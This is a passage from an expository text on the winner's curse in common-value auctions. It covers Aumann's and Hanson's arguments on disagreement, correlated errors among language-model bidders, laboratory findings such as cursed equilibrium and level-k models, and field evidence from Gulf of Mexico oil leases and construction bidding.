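because such a high signal probably contains a positive error. If 130 turns out to be the highest of the six signals, the estimate should fall by about another 10, to 109.

The second step is necessary because a bidder can't see its rivals' signals and learns something about them by winning. Smith and Winkler's decision maker doesn't need this step, because it has seen every estimate and learns nothing more from knowing which one is highest. Neither step corrects the overoptimism in Van den Steen's model, where the priors are too optimistic about the chosen option, because shrinking an estimate towards such a prior would preserve the error.

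### Whether disagreement is itself evidence

If a competent rival with the same data bids lower, its disagreement might be a sign that the winner's own model is faulty. It may therefore seem too convenient for the winner to blame the lower bid on a worse model.

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave the classic result behind this objection. Suppose two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both know these probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the probabilities must then be equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

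The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the two people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's information divides this set into smaller sets, and her probability for the event must be the same number in each, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. Her probability for the event given the whole set is therefore that number too. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Since they share a prior, they must assign the event the same probability given the whole set, so their numbers are equal.

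Aumann illustrates the result with two people who know nothing about a coin. One sees three heads and a tail, the other sees one head and three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. They announce probabilities of two thirds and one third for heads on the next toss, then keep revising their figures in light of each other's announcements until they agree. A sealed-bid auction allows no such exchange. The winner of a first-price auction may learn only that its rivals bid less, and by then it can't take back its bid.

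Aumann's theorem doesn't show that agents should have the same prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But he concedes that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) questions the assumption by asking why economists accept that people's preferences are personal but not that their probabilities are.

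*Competing Models* gives some reason to doubt the argument, often made by economists, that enough shared experience will remove disagreements. A bidder with the correct model and a bidder whose model includes one useless variable both eventually learn the true relationship, but their priors still influence which of them wins. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) also examine the economists' argument in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*.

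Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, takes the objection further by asking where different priors come from. Two astronomers with the same data might disagree about whether the universe is finite. Hanson shows that they can't consistently hold different priors on the question if each thinks that, whatever the size of the universe, he could just as easily have been given the other's prior. To keep his own prior, each has to believe that it was formed in a way that made it track the truth better than his colleague's. An optimist who thinks his optimism came from random genetic variation has no grounds for believing that it tracks the truth better than other people's priors.

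The argument seems especially strong for AI agents. If two agents differ only because their training started from different random numbers, neither has reason to think its own numbers led to more accurate beliefs. The online discussion *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* considers two AIs with different priors in a symmetrical situation. One participant suggests that each might infer that if it moved towards the other's beliefs, the other would do the same, and that both could then benefit, each by its own standards.

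An agent can answer Hanson if it has evidence that its model is better. A company that has tested its valuation model against later prices may reasonably give little weight to a rival's untested model. But the tests need to include items the company didn't win, since the items it won are a biased sample. The rival may also have a good record the company hasn't seen.

Two AI models often also differ because they learned from different data. Hanson's framework treats such differences as differences in information. If one agent has learned from ten thousand past sales that a certain flaw ruins a diamond, its low bid carries evidence that a rival trained on other sales lacks, even when both examine the same photographs of the stone. A rival's bid is therefore uninformative only if the agents have the same data about the item and also learned from the same past data, or at least know what the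 other learned.

An agent can allow for all this by giving some probability to its own model being wrong. Suppose two agents have the same data about a tract, and exactly one of their models gives its true value. The first agent's model puts the tract at 120. The agent doesn't know its rival's estimate but thinks 90 and 150 are equally likely, whichever model is right. Its overall estimate before the auction is therefore 120, however much it trusts its own model. If the agent with the higher estimate wins, the first agent learns from winning that its rival's estimate was 90.

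| Probability that the rival's model is the right one | Estimate after winning | Selection discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0 |
| 10% | 117 | 3 |
| 30% | 111 | 9 |
| 50% | 105 | 15 |

The bidders in *Competing Models* belong in the top row because they are certain that their own models are right. An agent belongs in the bottom row if it accepts Hanson's argument and sees no reason to prefer either model.

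An agent that can run its rival's model can adjust its estimate before the auction. If it gives that model a 30% probability of being right and calculates that the model's estimate is 90, it would lower its own estimate to 111 and bid accordingly. It would then learn nothing more from winning.

The gap between the two estimates can also be evidence about which model is wrong. Suppose a rival's estimate is this far below the agent's in half of the cases where the agent's model is wrong, but in only a tenth of the cases where it is right. An agent that initially gave its model a 30% probability of being wrong should raise that to 68%, which would lower its estimate to 99.5. Without this kind of adjustment, an agent with a badly faulty model would treat the wins with the widest margins as its best bargains.

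### Errors that all the bidders share

Each estimate can be thought of as the true value plus an error shared by all the bidders and an individual error. The highest estimate is likely to have a large individual error, but the shared error is the same for everybody, so it doesn't affect who wins. The selection discount should therefore depend only on the individual errors.

The table shows how this works for five bidders whose total errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. As before, they have no prior reason to favour one value over another.

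| Correlation between bidders' errors | Selection discount | Standard deviation of the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 19.0 |

As the correlation rises, the bidders agree more closely without becoming any more accurate. An agent that judged its accuracy by how close the bids were would badly overestimate it. An agent that knew the full size of its errors but assumed they were independent would subtract too much. At a correlation of 0.65, it would subtract 23.3 when the right adjustment for winning was only 13.8. The extra caution would partly protect it if the shared error was an overestimate, but otherwise it would miss good deals.

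The middle row uses a correlation measured for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared their scores with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because any mistake in a human rating would look like an error shared by all the models.

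Multiple-choice tests also show shared errors, though they don't give a correlation for the table. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common, but using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

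The overlap can be even greater in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that models from different companies can share wrong answers even when both are highly confident, but its evidence is weaker. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on only 46 questions, and not every result was statistically significant.

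Averaging several models' estimates before bidding may therefore help less than an agent hopes, because it reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared one. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority sometimes chose a wrong one. Asking a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

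The most informative rival is one whose errors are independent of the agent's own. If an agent outbids a single human appraiser whose errors are independent of its own but just as large, it should lower its estimate by 11.3. If it outbids four other agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with its own, it should lower its estimate by only 7.4. The appraiser's low bid is also evidence about the error that the agents share, which an agent can't detect by comparing its bid with the other agents' bids.

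## Why human bidders fail to allow for winning

When a bidder overpays in a real auction, it is hard to tell whether they ignored what winning implies or relied on a bad model of the item's value. Laboratory experiments can separate these two causes. The experimenter can tell every bidder exactly how the signals about the item's value are generated, so nobody needs their own valuation model, and can then calculate what each bidder should have bid.

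### Jars of coins and controlled signals

*I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports the earliest experiment, in which bidders formed their own estimates. In groups of 4 to 26, 419 MBA students bid for the contents of jars, such as 800 pennies or 160 nickels. Every jar was worth $8, which the students didn't know. Each student also wrote down an estimate of the jar's value, and the closest estimate earned $2.

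The students underestimated the jars, putting them at $5.13 on average. Yet the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth. Students on average bid well below their own estimates, so typical behaviour didn't cause most of this loss. But they didn't bid any less in larger groups, and those who were less sure of their estimates bid only slightly less, by about three cents for each extra dollar in their range of plausible values.

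Kagel and Levin note that a few extremely high bids had a large effect on the average winning bid. The students also had no practice and received no feedback between auctions, so a sceptic could dismiss the result as a beginner's mistake.

In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) gave bidders practice and feedback. Each signal was equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of the true value, the same setting as in the formulas for the selection discount. Bidders knew ε, and a bidder with signal x could rule out any loss by bidding x − ε. Bidders started with some cash, kept their profits, and had to stop if their losses used up the cash. After each first-price auction, they saw every bid, every signal and the true value.

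Beginners lost heavily in auctions of this kind. Over the first nine auctions, the winner lost an average of $2.57, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90. The highest bidder bid more than their signal minus the selection discount 82% of the time, and that amount is the most a bidder can pay without expecting a loss. Four in ten subjects went bankrupt.

People who had already taken part in at least one such experiment did better, but only in small groups:

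| Number of bidders | Winner's average profit | Profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

As the number of bidders grew, actual profits fell almost twice as far as equilibrium profits. Subjects bid more when they faced more rivals, although the equilibrium bid in this setting stays at x − ε. In later experiments with second-price auctions, subjects didn't change their bids when rivals were added, even though the correct bid falls.

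Kagel and Levin also tested how revenue changes when the seller announces the lowest signal to all bidders. With three or four bidders, the announcement raised revenue, as equilibrium theory predicts. With six or seven, it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, although theory predicted a rise of $1.78. Revenue probably fell because the announcement corrected the would-be winners' overestimates.

One objection was that the subjects had good reason to bid high, because they could lose only the cash they had in hand and the experimenter would bear the rest of any loss. Kagel and Levin reply that almost all their subjects had enough cash to make this unprofitable. If the objection were right, bidding would also have been boldest in small groups, but it was boldest in large ones. Lind and Plott replicated the experiment, making subjects who finished in debt work it off by photocopying and running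 errands, and got largely the same results.

### What experience changes

With more practice, bidders' average profits become positive. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) attributes this both to experience and to the bankruptcy of the worst overbidders. Bankruptcies would raise average profits even if nobody learned anything, because the remaining bidders had bid less from the start. Even among experienced bidders, profits stayed far below the equilibrium level, and a sizeable minority of bids were too high to break even.

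The survivors seem to learn only a narrow lesson. People who made money against two or three rivals lost money against five or six, so they had probably learned how far to shade their bids in one situation without learning why. Professional experience doesn't carry over reliably either. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) cites an experiment in which construction managers who bid for real contracts did no better than students. The managers may have relied on rules of thumb from their trade that they couldn't apply to an abstract auction.

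Kagel and Levin report that experienced bidders in English auctions reached almost the same prices as equilibrium theory predicts. But the bidders used a rule of thumb instead of processing the information from rivals' exits in the way the theory describes. The rule happened to give nearly the same answers for the signals in that experiment.

### Cursed equilibrium

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models the mistake with a single parameter, χ (chi), which runs from 0 to 1. Each bidder correctly predicts how often rivals will make each possible bid, but assigns probability χ to those bids being unrelated to the rivals' information. At χ = 0, the bidder infers everything that winning implies, and the model reduces to ordinary equilibrium. At χ = 1, the bidder infers nothing from winning and is called "fully cursed".

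A bidder can misunderstand its rivals' bids even when it knows them well. Eyster and Rabin suggest that this could happen when bidders study the bids from past auctions without ever finding out what the losers knew or what the items turned out to be worth.

In a second-price auction, the equilibrium bid is

b(x) = (1 − χ) · v(x, x) + χ · r(x)

where r(x) is the item's expected value given the bidder's own signal alone, and v(x, x) is its expected value if the best rival signal were also x. A partly cursed bidder's bid is therefore a weighted average of the fully cursed bid and the correct one.

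In an experiment by Avery and Kagel (1997), two bidders receive signals x and y, each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 4, and the item is worth x + y. A fully cursed bidder uses the rival's average signal, 2.5, in place of y and bids x + 2.5. The correct bid is 2x, which is again the item's value if the rival had the same signal.

| Signal | Equilibrium bid, 2x | Fully cursed bid, x + 2.5 | Inexperienced subjects, 1.13x + 2.64 | Experienced subjects, 1.34x + 1.99 |
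|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The last two columns come from lines that Avery and Kagel fitted to their subjects' bids. The inexperienced subjects' line is statistically indistinguishable from the fully cursed one and clearly different from 2x. The experienced subjects' line differs from both but is closer to the cursed one.

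With signals of 1.5 and 2, the item is worth 3.5. In equilibrium the winner pays 3 and makes 0.5, but if both bidders are fully cursed, the winner pays 4 and loses 0.5. When signals are high, cursed bidders bid too little and the winner gains from the mistake. Averaged over all possible signals, fully cursed bidding cuts the winner's profit from 1 to 0.5.

This experiment rules out some other explanations. Bidders can't be overconfident about their own information, because each knows exactly how much their signal adds to the value. Different priors can't explain the bids either, since 2x remains an equilibrium bid whatever the bidders believe about how the signals are distributed. Eyster and Rabin concede that subjects might have been drawn towards bids in the middle of the possible range. That would explain these results, but not those from auctions where people overbid whatever their signal.

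The model fits inexperienced subjects imperfectly. Their best-fitting χ is 1.48, which is above the model's maximum, partly because some of them bid more than the item could have been worth. For experienced subjects, the best-fitting χ is 0.63.

Cursed equilibrium also explains why profits turn into losses as groups grow. In Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions, away from the ends of the range of values, the bid is

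b(x) = x − ε + χε(n−2)/n

where n is the number of bidders. The table shows the winner's average profit for ε = 20.

| Bidders | Not cursed (χ = 0) | Half cursed (χ = 0.5) | Fully cursed (χ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| 7 | 5 | −2.1 | −9.3 |

Half-cursed bidders make money in groups of four and lose money in groups of seven, even though they reason equally well in both. Their bids rise from x − 15 to x − 12.9, much as the subjects' bids rose. When Eyster and Rabin fitted χ to Kagel and Levin's data, it averaged between 0.41 and 0.64 for groups of four to seven, with no upward trend. For groups of three it was 1.63, so those subjects must have overbid for some other reason as well. People also tend to bid above equilibrium in first-price auctions with private values, where there is no selection discount to neglect.

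### Cursed bidding without equilibrium

Cohen and Li question cursed equilibrium because it assumes that bidders have enough experience to predict the pattern of rivals' bids, and such bidders should also have noticed that they keep losing money. Failing to allow for winning is most common among beginners, who have had no chance to learn how their rivals bid.

Their alternative, cursed rationalizability, keeps the mistake but drops the assumption that bidders predict their rivals correctly. It starts with every possible bid and removes those that a cursed bidder would not make under any belief about the rivals' play. It then repeats this, allowing only beliefs in which the rivals choose from the remaining bids.

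In Avery and Kagel's auction, a fully cursed bidder can work out its bid in a single step. It thinks it can learn nothing from its rival's bid, so it treats the item as having a private value of x + 2.5. Given that belief, Vickrey's argument implies that bidding x + 2.5 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rival bids. If the bidder thinks every rival bid is possible, x + 2.5 is its only best bid.

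Cursed bidding can therefore occur in a one-time sale, such as the auction of a particular tract of seabed. Cohen and Li acknowledge that existing experiments don't show whether their theory or cursed equilibrium is right, because both theories make the same predictions in those experiments.

Both predict the results better than ordinary equilibrium does when one bidder has a known advantage. In some of Avery and Kagel's auctions, one bidder received an extra $1 for winning. In ordinary equilibrium, that bidder should always win. The rival bids less for fear of winning only when the item is worth little, which makes it safer for the advantaged bidder to bid more. If both bidders are fully cursed, the advantaged bidder should win about 78% of the time. In the experiments, advantaged bidders won 62% to 71% of the time.

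### Wrong beliefs or missing inferences

*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) offers a different explanation, that bidders reason correctly from mistaken beliefs about their rivals. In a level-k model, people think only a few steps ahead. A level-1 bidder makes the best reply to an imaginary rival who bids at random, a level-2 bidder to a level-1 bidder, and so on. In most experiments, the model classifies people mainly as level 1 or level 2.

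A level-1 bidder assumes its rival bids at random, so it infers nothing about the rival's signal from winning. In Avery and Kagel's auction, it bids its own signal x plus 2.5, as a fully cursed bidder would. A level-2 bidder expects its rival, with signal y, to bid y + 2.5. If it wins, it expects to pay that amount for an item worth x + y, making a profit of x − 2.5 whatever y is. It should therefore bid high enough to be sure of winning if x is above 2.5, and low enough to be sure of losing if x is below 2.5.

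The level-k model can also account for some overbidding in private-value auctions, but cursed equilibrium can't. In these auctions, a rival's information is irrelevant to what the item is worth to the bidder, so cursed equilibrium predicts the same bids as ordinary equilibrium.

Experiments suggest that wrong beliefs about rivals do not cause the winner's curse. In *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) had subjects bid for an item worth the higher of two bidders' signals. The correct bid is the bidder's own signal, because that is what the item would be worth if the two tied. In one version, subjects bid against a computer that used their own earlier bids, which left little room for wrong beliefs about their rival, but they overbid about as much as before. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa that also had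 subjects bid against their own past behaviour and also found evidence against wrong beliefs about rivals as the cause.

People overbid even when there is no other player. Charness and Levin showed this with a game about buying a company, in which they replaced the seller with a card that the subject turned over. Crawford and Iriberri accept that an earlier version of this result points to limited reasoning rather than uncertainty about other people. They reply that something like a level-k model might still describe how people first respond to problems of the same difficulty.

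A third explanation is that people struggle to draw conclusions from events that haven't happened. To work out the selection discount in a sealed-bid auction, a bidder has to imagine having won and reason from that. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, studied a similar problem in voting. Their subjects voted alongside computers whose votes carried information about the right choice. A subject's vote mattered only if the computers' votes were evenly split, so subjects needed to consider what an even split would imply. They did much better when they saw the computers' votes first than when they had to imagine them.

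Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, turn this idea into a model. They draw the auction as a chain of causes:

x → own bid → who wins ← rival's bid ← y

A fully rational bidder can follow the whole chain of inference from its own bid to the rival's signal. Ellis and Spiegler consider a bidder who can make two steps of inference from what it knows, but none from events it only imagines. It can work out its chance of winning from its own bid, but the rival's signal is three steps away, and it can't reason from an imagined win to get closer. It therefore keeps its original beliefs about the signal and overbids. If it sees the rival's bid, the signal is only one step away and the bidder infers it correctly. This may explain why people come closer to equilibrium in English auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

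This third explanation seems the most plausible. It accounts for overbidding against a card or a copy of oneself, and for the improvement when other people's actions are visible. It also fits Charness and Levin's finding that overbidding largely disappeared when they presented a simple version of their task as a choice between lotteries, which meant subjects didn't have to work out the possible outcomes themselves.

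### The common-probability puzzle

One finding is hard to reconcile with any of the three explanations. *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2023) compared ordinary common-value auctions with auctions for a lottery ticket. The ticket's prize was fixed and known, but its chance of paying out was uncertain, and each bidder had a signal about that chance.

If the prize is 100, a ticket with a 60% chance of paying out is worth 60 on average. For a bidder who cares only about average profit, bidding for a ticket whose chance of paying out is uncertain is therefore the same problem as bidding for an item of uncertain value. Yet subjects overbid substantially when the value was uncertain but bid close to equilibrium when the chance of paying out was uncertain.

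Failing to imagine winning should cause overbidding in both auctions, and so should mistakenly believing that rivals bid at random. How people turn uncertain information into a bid also seems to matter, so good bids in the lottery version are weak evidence that people understand the selection discount.

### Misreading rivals in an open auction

Bidders who see their rivals' actions can make a different mistake. *A Winner's Blessing?* (Rosato, 2026) studies English auctions in which bidders learn from each rival's exit but overlook that their rivals learn from exits too. They allow for the winner's curse, but treat every exit as if it reflected only the private information of the bidder who left.

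Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol bid for a watch whose resale value is the sum of their signals, which are 90, 60 and 30. At first, each plans to drop out when the price reaches three times their own signal, since that would be the watch's value if all three signals were equal. Carol drops out at 90, so the others infer that her signal is 30.

If Bob reasons correctly, he asks what the watch would be worth if Ann's signal were also 60. It would be worth 60 + 60 + 30 = 150, so he stays in the bidding until the price reaches 150. Ann pays 150 for a watch worth 180 and makes 30.

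Now suppose Bob thinks that Ann still plans to leave at three times her signal. If she left at a price of 135, he would take her signal to be 45 and value the watch at 60 + 45 + 30 = 135. He would expect to lose money by winning at any higher price, so he leaves at 135. But Ann also became more cautious after Carol left, so if she left at such a price, her signal would be higher than Bob thinks. Ann now makes 45 instead of 30, a gain Rosato calls the "winner's blessing".

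The same bidder wins as before, so the mistake only transfers money from the seller to the winner. In auctions with four or more bidders, the errors build up, because people also underestimate the signals of bidders who dropped out earlier. Rosato shows that when at least three bidders have independent signals, an English auction raises less revenue than a sealed-bid one. When signals are affiliated, the loss can be large enough to reverse Milgrom and Weber's ranking, which puts the English auction first.

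The result is theoretical, but Rosato cites an experiment that is consistent with it. In a three-bidder auction, people bid closer to equilibrium when an exit directly revealed the item's value than when they had to work out how the exit would change another bidder's behaviour.

### Auctions designed for cursed bidders

A seller who knows that bidders are cursed could change the auction instead of waiting for them to learn. In *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents*, Chen, Eden and Wang (2021) look for rules under which cursed bidders report their signals honestly and never pay more than the item is worth. A seller might want this because a company that overpays for radio spectrum could go bankrupt and leave the public without a service, or because bidders who lose money may not come back.

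The main example is an auction of two wallets. Alice and Bob each know how much is in their own wallet, and any amount from $0 to $100 is equally likely. The winner gets the contents of both and pays the loser's bid. If Alice has $30 and is fully cursed, she assumes Bob has the average of $50 and bids $80. If Bob bids the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30. On average, the two wallets then hold $45 and she pays $65.

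Chen, Eden and Wang propose selling only if the loser's wallet holds at least $50, so the winner can't have overestimated it. This protection rules out most sales, because both wallets must hold at least $50, which happens only a quarter of the time.

The seller could sell more often by compensating winners for their overestimates, but those payments would reduce its revenue. Cursed bidders usually bring the seller more money in an ordinary second-price auction, but if the seller must ensure that nobody overpays, its maximum revenue falls as bidders become more cursed.

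Without compensation, the amount of trade possible depends on how the bidders' signals determine the item's value. If the item is worth the highest signal, the seller can never sell it. If it is worth the sum of the signals, as with the wallets, the best auction without compensation achieves at least half of the possible benefit from trade when there are many bidders.

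## Overbidding in the field: oil leases, construction contracts and coins

Outside the laboratory, researchers often see only the bids. If an oil company pays $50 million for a tract and finds nothing, it may have ignored the fact that winning implied its estimate was probably too high, or it may have bid sensibly and been unlucky.

### Why overbidding is hard to prove

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, cite a proof that the same bids can fit either a common-value or a private-value model. Checking whether bidders bid less when they have more rivals doesn't do much to tell the two models apart. A growing selection discount can lower bids, but bidders with private values in first-price auctions sometimes have reason to bid less too.

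Researchers who know the item's true value can calculate the winner's profit, but a low profit has several possible causes. Competition may have pushed up the price. All the bidders may have relied on the same mistaken forecast, an error that no selection discount would correct. Some bidders may also accept a low average return for a small chance of a very large one.

Offshore oil and gas leases offer unusually good evidence because the US government announces every bid and records what each tract later produces. But tracts produced for 15 years on average, so the steep rise in oil prices in the 1970s makes some earlier bids look better than they were. Hendricks and colleagues therefore valued each tract's output at the prices on the day of the sale and left out sales after 1970.

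### What the Gulf of Mexico leases returned

Capen, Clapp and Campbell reported in 1971 that, apart from cheap land bought before 1950, the Gulf of Mexico had paid the oil industry less than a credit union would have. In a much larger study, *Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sales* (1980), Mead, Sorensen and colleagues also found low returns on 1,223 leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Companies abandoned 62% of them without producing anything, and another 15% produced oil or gas but lost money. Overall, the leases returned 11.4% a year before tax, compared with 19.8% for US manufacturing. Even if future oil and gas prices had been 50% higher than the study assumed, the return would have been only 13%.

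The gap narrows after tax. In *Additional Studies of Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Sales* (1980), the same team put the figures at 9.0% for the leases and 11.5% for manufacturing. They warned that the comparison is rough, partly because the manufacturing figures come from company accounts and the lease figures from estimated cash flows.

Returns were lowest on the leases that attracted the most bidders:

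| Number of bidders | Leases | Average winning bid | Yearly return after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | $0.47 million | 11.1% |
| 2 | 245 | $0.96 million | 10.5% |
| 3–4 | 254 | $2.42 million | 10.0% |
| 5 or more | 313 | $5.38 million | 7.8% |

Lohrenz and Oden (1973) had already found a similar pattern in *Bidding and production relationships for federal OCS leases*. Leases with the most and highest bids tended to produce more revenue, but less per dollar bid.

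Mead and colleagues also looked at 271 nearby leases that Louisiana had sold in the 1940s. Those leases attracted an average of 1.4 bids each and returned 19.0% a year before tax. The first federal leases off Louisiana, sold in 1954 and 1955, attracted 3.7 bids each and returned 7.8%. The federal tracts seem to have been about as good as the state ones. If the winning bids are left out of the costs, the state leases would have returned 19.5% and the federal leases of 1954 to 1969 would have returned 19.1%.

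Mead and colleagues concluded that competition for the leases was intense. But competition should push returns down only to a normal level. They suggest that companies may have been hoping for a giant discovery, or may have wanted the inside knowledge that owning a tract would give them in later sales nearby. Alternatively, the success of the state leases may have made all the companies too optimistic. The returns alone can't show which explanation is right.

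### How much bad news winning brought

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) judged nearly the same leases more favourably in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*. After subtracting the winning bid, royalties and drilling costs, they found an average profit of $1.63 million per lease in 1972 dollars. They counted a lease as profitable if it returned more than 5% a year after inflation, a lower threshold than the return on manufacturing. They also left out the cost of surveys before the sale.

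They then asked what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered. They also calculated the factor by which each company should, in hindsight, have multiplied all its bids to earn the most. The table shows the results for four companies and for all bidders together.

| Company | Profit per lease won ($ million) | Profit per tract if it had won every one ($ million) | Best factor for its bids |
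|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
| Gulf | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.75 |
| Standard Oil of California | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Texaco | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |
| All bidders | 1.63 | 3.76 | – |

Most companies did worse on the tracts they won than they would have done on all the tracts they bid for, as expected under the winner's curse. Many would also have earned more by bidding less. Standard Oil of California could have raised its total profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting every bid by 70%. But the most profitable factor by which to scale a company's bids sometimes depended on one or two tracts, so luck may explain part of the difference between companies.

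Texaco's bids were too high even for the average tract it bid on, so it would have lost money without any selection effect. A correct selection discount would have reduced its losses, but the company also needed a better way of valuing tracts.

The difference between the two profit columns doesn't measure the selection effect precisely, because a company's losing bids also tend to be lower than its winning ones. Hendricks and colleagues solved this problem by comparing tracts that had received the same bid. For each size of bid, they compared two averages:

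E[V | bid b] − E[V | bid b and win]

The study compared the average value of all tracts on which a large company bid b with the average value of those it won with that bid. The difference is a field estimate of how much a company should lower its estimate of a tract's value on learning that it won. The sample was "wildcat" tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled, so the companies had information of similar quality. The study followed 12 large companies and consortia, and measured competition by how many of them had bid on the tract or near it.

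Winning lowered the expected value by an average of $2.7 million, in 1982 dollars, on tracts with up to six such potential bidders, and by $6.1 million on tracts with seven or more. The average winning bid across the whole sample was $6.2 million. These estimates of the drop in value are uncertain, with standard errors of $1.2 million and $1.6 million respectively. The selection effect could also partly reflect differences between tracts that the companies could see but the researchers couldn't.

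Most companies bid low enough to allow for this bad news. The average tract was worth $10.5 million after royalties and drilling costs, which left a profit of $4.3 million before the cost of surveys and preparing bids. On the more contested tracts, the large companies, again except Texaco, bid about a third of the average value of the tracts they won.

### Whether the companies bid the right amount

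A profitable bid can still be too high. To test for this, Hendricks and colleagues used the bids to infer what the companies thought the tracts were worth.

Suppose a company bids $5 million and has a 40% chance of winning, and each extra million would raise that chance by eight percentage points. A slightly higher bid would cost the company more whenever it would have won anyway. Its only benefit would be to win tracts on which the best rival had bid almost the same. If the company has chosen its bid well, the cost and benefit must balance, which means that it values those tracts at

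5 + 0.40/0.08 = $10 million

The researchers compared such figures with the actual value of tracts on which the two bids were almost equal. If those tracts were worth only $8 million on average, the company had overestimated them. If companies ignored what winning implied, the inferred value would match the average value of all tracts that received a $5 million bid. The researchers rejected this last pattern at both levels of competition.

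On the more contested tracts, the inferred and actual values matched fairly well, except for very low bids and bids above $10 million. On the less contested tracts, companies that bid much more than $1 million appear to have overestimated what the tracts were worth. Companies didn't lose money on these tracts, but they could have made more by bidding less. In the laboratory, by contrast, people did worst in large groups.

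The study also casts doubt on an earlier sign of overbidding. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau had found that wildcat leases with seven or more actual bidders lost money on average. They noted that this could happen even if every company bid sensibly, because nobody knew in advance how many rivals would be seriously interested. A company that sets its selection discount for four bidders will subtract too little if seven turn up and too much if two do, so it will earn less in crowded auctions even if its discount is right on average. When Hendricks and colleagues grouped tracts by the number of potential bidders instead, average profit hardly changed with competition.

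At least one company, Atlantic, used an explicit model of the winner's curse. According to AAPG Explorer, its first attempt to correct its overbidding went too far. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, the geophysicists reduced the expected size of the deposits, and Campbell took roughly another 30% off the bids, after which the company bought nothing. It later adopted a rule to bid about 30% of its estimate, depending on competition and uncertainty, and used its bidding model for more than 30 years. Capen recalled that this saved about $300 million in one sale.

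Such a large discount makes sense only if estimates vary widely. The second-highest bid on a wildcat tract averaged 56% of the highest. Atlantic's managers let Capen publish the method partly because the company would gain if its rivals also bid less. The head of research called this "legalized collusion".

### Tracts next to a known deposit

Companies that own a neighbouring tract know more than their rivals because they have drilled there. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, studied 114 tracts next to known deposits. Companies with a neighbouring tract won 62% of the tracts they bid on and earned large profits. The other companies roughly broke even, as theory predicts for bidders who know only what is public.

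The outsiders lost money when no neighbour bid and made money when they outbid one. The losses alone would look like the winner's curse, but the gains offset them, which suggests that the outsiders had lowered their bids enough to allow for their rivals' better information.

The neighbours may have profited from more than their information. Seventy-four of the tracts had several neighbours, but fewer than a quarter of these tracts received bids from more than one of them. Competition between equally informed neighbours should have reduced their profits. Hendricks and Porter suspect that the neighbours coordinated their bids, which was legal at the time.

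### Contractors at work and in the laboratory

Construction companies also have long experience of bidding, but the company with the lowest cost estimate usually wins. Executives from successful construction companies did no better than students in the laboratory auctions that Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) ran for *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*.

Dyer and Kagel (1996), in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, then examined how contractors avoid the winner's curse at work. One explanation is that the industry lets them withdraw some bad bids. Suppose four contractors estimate the cost of a job at 82, 97, 103 and 112, and each adds 10 for profit. The lowest bid is 92 and the next is 107. If the job will cost 100, the winner stands to lose 8. When the client reads out the bids, the winner learns that it bid 15 below the next contractor, which suggests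 it may have left something out. If it finds an arithmetic error, it can often withdraw without penalty.

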